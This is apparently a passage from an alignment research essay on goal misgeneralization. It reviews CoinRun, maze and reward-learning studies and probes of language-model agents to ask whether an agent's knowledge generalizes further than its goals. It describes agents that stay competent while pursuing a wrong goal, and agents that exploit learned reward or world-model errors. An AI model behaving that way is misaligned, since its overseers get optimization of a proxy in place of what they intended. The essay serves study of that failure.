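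An observer who sees only behavior can easily confuse the two. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) asked people to explain why a simulated agent had chosen one place to eat over another. Some said the agent preferred it, others that the agent didn't know a nearer shop was open. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that nobody can infer a reward function from behavior without assumptions about how the agent plans. With such assumptions, even an agent's failures can reveal its goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models an agent that plans only a limited way ahead. In one example the agent wastes its only key and can no longer reach any gem, but the method still identifies the gem it wanted.

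### Where the objective is stored

The split requires a reward predictor, and many agents don't use one when they act. *orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post, discusses the common assumption that an intelligent system consists of a world model, a set of values and a planner. Model-free agents learn a policy or a value function directly from reward, so their knowledge and objectives are mixed together. This makes them less adaptable when the reward changes, but they are cheaper to run because they don't have to plan. Even among agents that do have separate parts, the objective is stored in different places:

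| Design | What determines the goal when the agent acts |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero and KataGo | The rules score finished games, while the value estimate and policy prior guide the search before that |
| MuZero | The reward predictor, value estimate and policy prior together |
| Dreamer | The actor, which learned from the reward predictor and critic during training |
| LeWM | A goal image from the user and a distance between learned codes |

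In Dreamer, correcting the reward predictor after training doesn't change the agent's behavior until the actor is trained again. In MuZero, the same correction changes the predicted rewards within the search horizon, but the value estimate and policy prior still reflect the old rewards. Measuring only one component can therefore miss the objective that controls behavior.

### World knowledge that depends on the goal

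The transition model is also an imperfect stand-in for knowledge. MuZero trains its dynamics function only through predictions of rewards, values and policies, so what the function learns depends on the objective. Training a model to predict observations removes this dependence, but its training data still come from agents or people pursuing goals.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, show why this matters. If the policy π collected the data, the average next state after s is

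T^π(s′|s) = Σ π(a|s) T(s′|s,a), with the sum running over the actions a.

Wherever the policy nearly always takes the same action, a model can fit the data by learning T^π and ignoring the action. In recordings of an agent that always walks right, "the agent moves one cell to the right" is a perfect prediction. The model may then predict the same result for a step to the left.

To look for this shortcut, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others and measured how much the model's output changed. It changed less when the goal had strongly constrained the expert's behavior. In Push-T, for example, an agent that is far from the block almost always moves toward it. Low sensitivity is consistent with the shortcut but doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

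They also trained models on four tasks and tested them on eight variants with new goals, such as avoiding the block instead of pushing it. The physics stayed the same, and each variant used familiar positions and actions in unfamiliar combinations. To rule out errors in vision, they gave some models the true state instead of an image. These models planned as well as on the original task, or better, in variants that required only free movement. In variants that required contact with objects, the same models consistently did worse, and their prediction errors often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Models that learned from images usually lost more performance.

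This is good evidence that knowledge of contact can fail when only the goal changes. It doesn't show that this knowledge generalizes less well than a learned objective, because the experimenters gave the planner its new goal.

### Why values are harder to learn

Even if an agent's value estimate fails before an independently trained transition model, the reason may be sparse rewards, targets that change with the policy, bootstrapping or a search that favors overestimated states, rather than any special weakness of objectives.

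Search also exploits transition errors, which the agent in *World Models* used to make fireballs vanish. But errors in the value estimate are more directly open to exploitation, because the planner maximizes that estimate.

Two of these causes can be ruled out for rewards learned from human preferences, since their targets don't change with the policy and involve no bootstrapping. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) describes learned rewards that had very low error on test data but led to poor policies when agents optimized them. The agents moved away from the states on which the reward had been trained and found behavior with high predicted reward but low true reward. Noisy preferences, missing information about the state, and irrelevant features that happened to correlate with the preferences made this worse.

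So an objective can fail without moving targets or bootstrapping, although sparse information and selection could still be causes. Like the frozen Atari reward model, this result also counts against the argument in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that is based on how easy reward models are to train.

A control experiment could help separate the remaining causes. Researchers could train the same network to predict another future event as rare as the reward, such as a collision with one kind of enemy, using the same policy, discount factor and bootstrapping. If this prediction failed as early as the value estimate on states that no search had selected, the likely problem would be long-range forecasting. If the value estimate failed clearly earlier, that would be some evidence of a weakness specific to objectives.

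### The agent that runs past the coin

The closest component-level evidence comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

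The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, moving right had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin. When 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin much less often, and adding more of these levels reduced the misses further.

These agents learned with PPO, a model-free method that trains an actor and a critic. The two share a network that processes images. The agents have no transition model or reward predictor. To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

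In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. This actor had learned from the critic's estimates, but it kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. They conclude that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

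This finding makes it harder to treat the value estimate as the agent's objective. It is also unclear why the critic makes this error. The critic may count the wall itself as rewarding, or it may predict that a coin will be there, as one always was in training. The experiments had no reward predictor to compare against, so they can't show which explanation is right.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behavior in mazes. Agents trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 percent of 102 cases. In a game that rewards opening chests, agents trained with few keys and many chests went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need.

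To distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence, the paper compares the probability that a path came from an agent seeking some reward with the probability that it came from a device following fixed responses to its observations. Goal misgeneralization means that the true reward is low but the reward-seeking explanation is more probable. On paths that the researchers constructed in a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place came from a reward-seeking agent, and 0.07 that an aimless path did. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so in CoinRun the researchers judge by watching how the agent behaves.

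The CoinRun experiment shows that an agent can stay competent after a change that exposes a wrong goal. It doesn't establish whether competence or the goal generally fails first, because the test moved only the coin. The obstacles came from the same generator as in training, so the agent's skill at avoiding them wasn't tested under a comparable shift. If the researchers had left the coin at the end and added an unfamiliar kind of enemy, the agent might have died on its way to the correct goal.

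### Different training, different goals

In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level during training. The agent then got the coin wherever it appeared in the test levels. This narrow range of positions was enough to separate the coin from the wall.

It is less certain how much attention the original agent paid to the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin less often than a policy that treated the coin as invisible. *CoinRun* (2023), which used a different baseline and tested on 50,000 levels, found an advantage of only 3.63 percent for the standard agent. The standard agent may have this advantage because it avoids monsters and lava, and so survives long enough to hit the coin by accident.

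The choice of training levels also matters. Levels with the coin in the middle hardly affect an agent's average return if they are rare, but an agent that runs past the coin there loses everything it could have earned. Training by *minimax regret* concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an idealized version is guaranteed to prevent this kind of failure, while training for the best average return is not. Existing versions helped, but agents sometimes still learned the wrong goal. These versions can select a level that exposes the wrong goal only if the level generator can produce one.

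### Looking for goals separately from beliefs

Later studies measure goals more systematically. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 model-free agents to reach one colored shape in a maze, or first one and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including some with new colors and shapes. To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score and modeled the probability of choosing X over Y as

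1 / (1 + e^−(score(X) − score(Y)))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the other pairs, so the agents had fairly coherent preferences in situations that training had not covered.

Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, and a feature that already had value made it harder for new features to gain value. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color, but Langosco and colleagues' maze agents had favored color, so the feature a goal attaches to seems to depend on details of the objects and the training. Brown and Young didn't measure what their agents knew about the mazes.

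Other researchers have studied the internals of agents that plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the internal activity of an agent that plays Sokoban. The probes could predict where the agent would move and which way it would push boxes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) replaced the output module of a similar network with such probes, which let it play beyond its training distribution. The internal plan had apparently generalized further than the part that turned it into moves. That paper and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which describes how such a network builds its plans, both leave identifying the network's goal to future research.

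*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to separating ignorance from a wrong goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, to walk to a goal square in a grid it could fully see. They used probes to decode a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, then checked its moves against the real grid and the decoded map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map.

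That figure probably overstates the role of ignorance. In an open grid, two of the four moves often shorten the path, so a bad move can by chance be correct according to an inaccurate map. The share was 88.4 percent in grids with few walls but 37.4 percent in mazes without loops, where only one move is correct. Arghal and colleagues also found a hint of a competing goal. When the grid contained a useless key, the model collected it in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

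An agent can also make bad moves because it fails to act on its own beliefs and preferences. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used probes to estimate the same model's beliefs about its location, and inferred its preferences from its moves. They divided the expected loss from each move into a part due to uncertainty about the state and a part due to choosing a worse action than the model's beliefs and preferences supported. With reasoning, the loss from action choice fell from 0.467 to 0.268, but the decoded beliefs became less precise and the loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way, then walked into it.

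The inferred preferences were only a rough guide. They predicted 45.2 percent of the moves in new situations after reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Okcu and colleagues point out that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. Still, correct knowledge and a correct goal may not be enough if the model fails to connect them to its actions.

### What a defender can claim

The collapse of value estimates in KataGo and the offline agents gives the alignment argument little support, but CoinRun supports it directly. The CoinRun agents remained competent while their behavior served the wrong goal, even though the reward function was correct. Brown and Young measured coherent preferences, which makes it less plausible that such behavior is just confusion. Learned reward models add a case where the objective is a separate part that fails under optimization.

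Theory also gives reason to expect that a competent agent with the wrong goal understands its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide range of long-term goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an algorithm can recover this model from the agent's choices. No similar theorem shows that the agent must have learned the goal its designers intended. The proof gives no useful guarantee for agents limited to the simplest goals, so it applies better to the advanced systems that worry alignment researchers than to an agent that only runs to the right.

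The defender can therefore claim that when training doesn't distinguish the intended goal from another, an agent can keep its skills and pursue the other goal. More skill alone won't correct the agent's goal.

### What a critic can claim

A critic can accept this evidence and still deny that an agent's knowledge usually generalizes further than its goals. Most of the component evidence concerns forecasts or rewards, and none of these studies applied the same shifts from the same training data to both a learned objective and a learned transition model. Nam and colleagues also show that a model of contact can fail when the agent has the correct goal. When goals did fail, a small amount of varied data often corrected them.

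The critic's best explanation is that any learned function can fail when its training data fit two rules equally well. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was always next to the end wall, and touching it gave the reward and ended the episode. A reward predictor could learn that reaching the wall gives the reward, and a transition model could just as well learn that reaching the wall ends the episode. In a level with the coin in the middle, both would be wrong at the same moment, and the transition model's error would be about how the world works.
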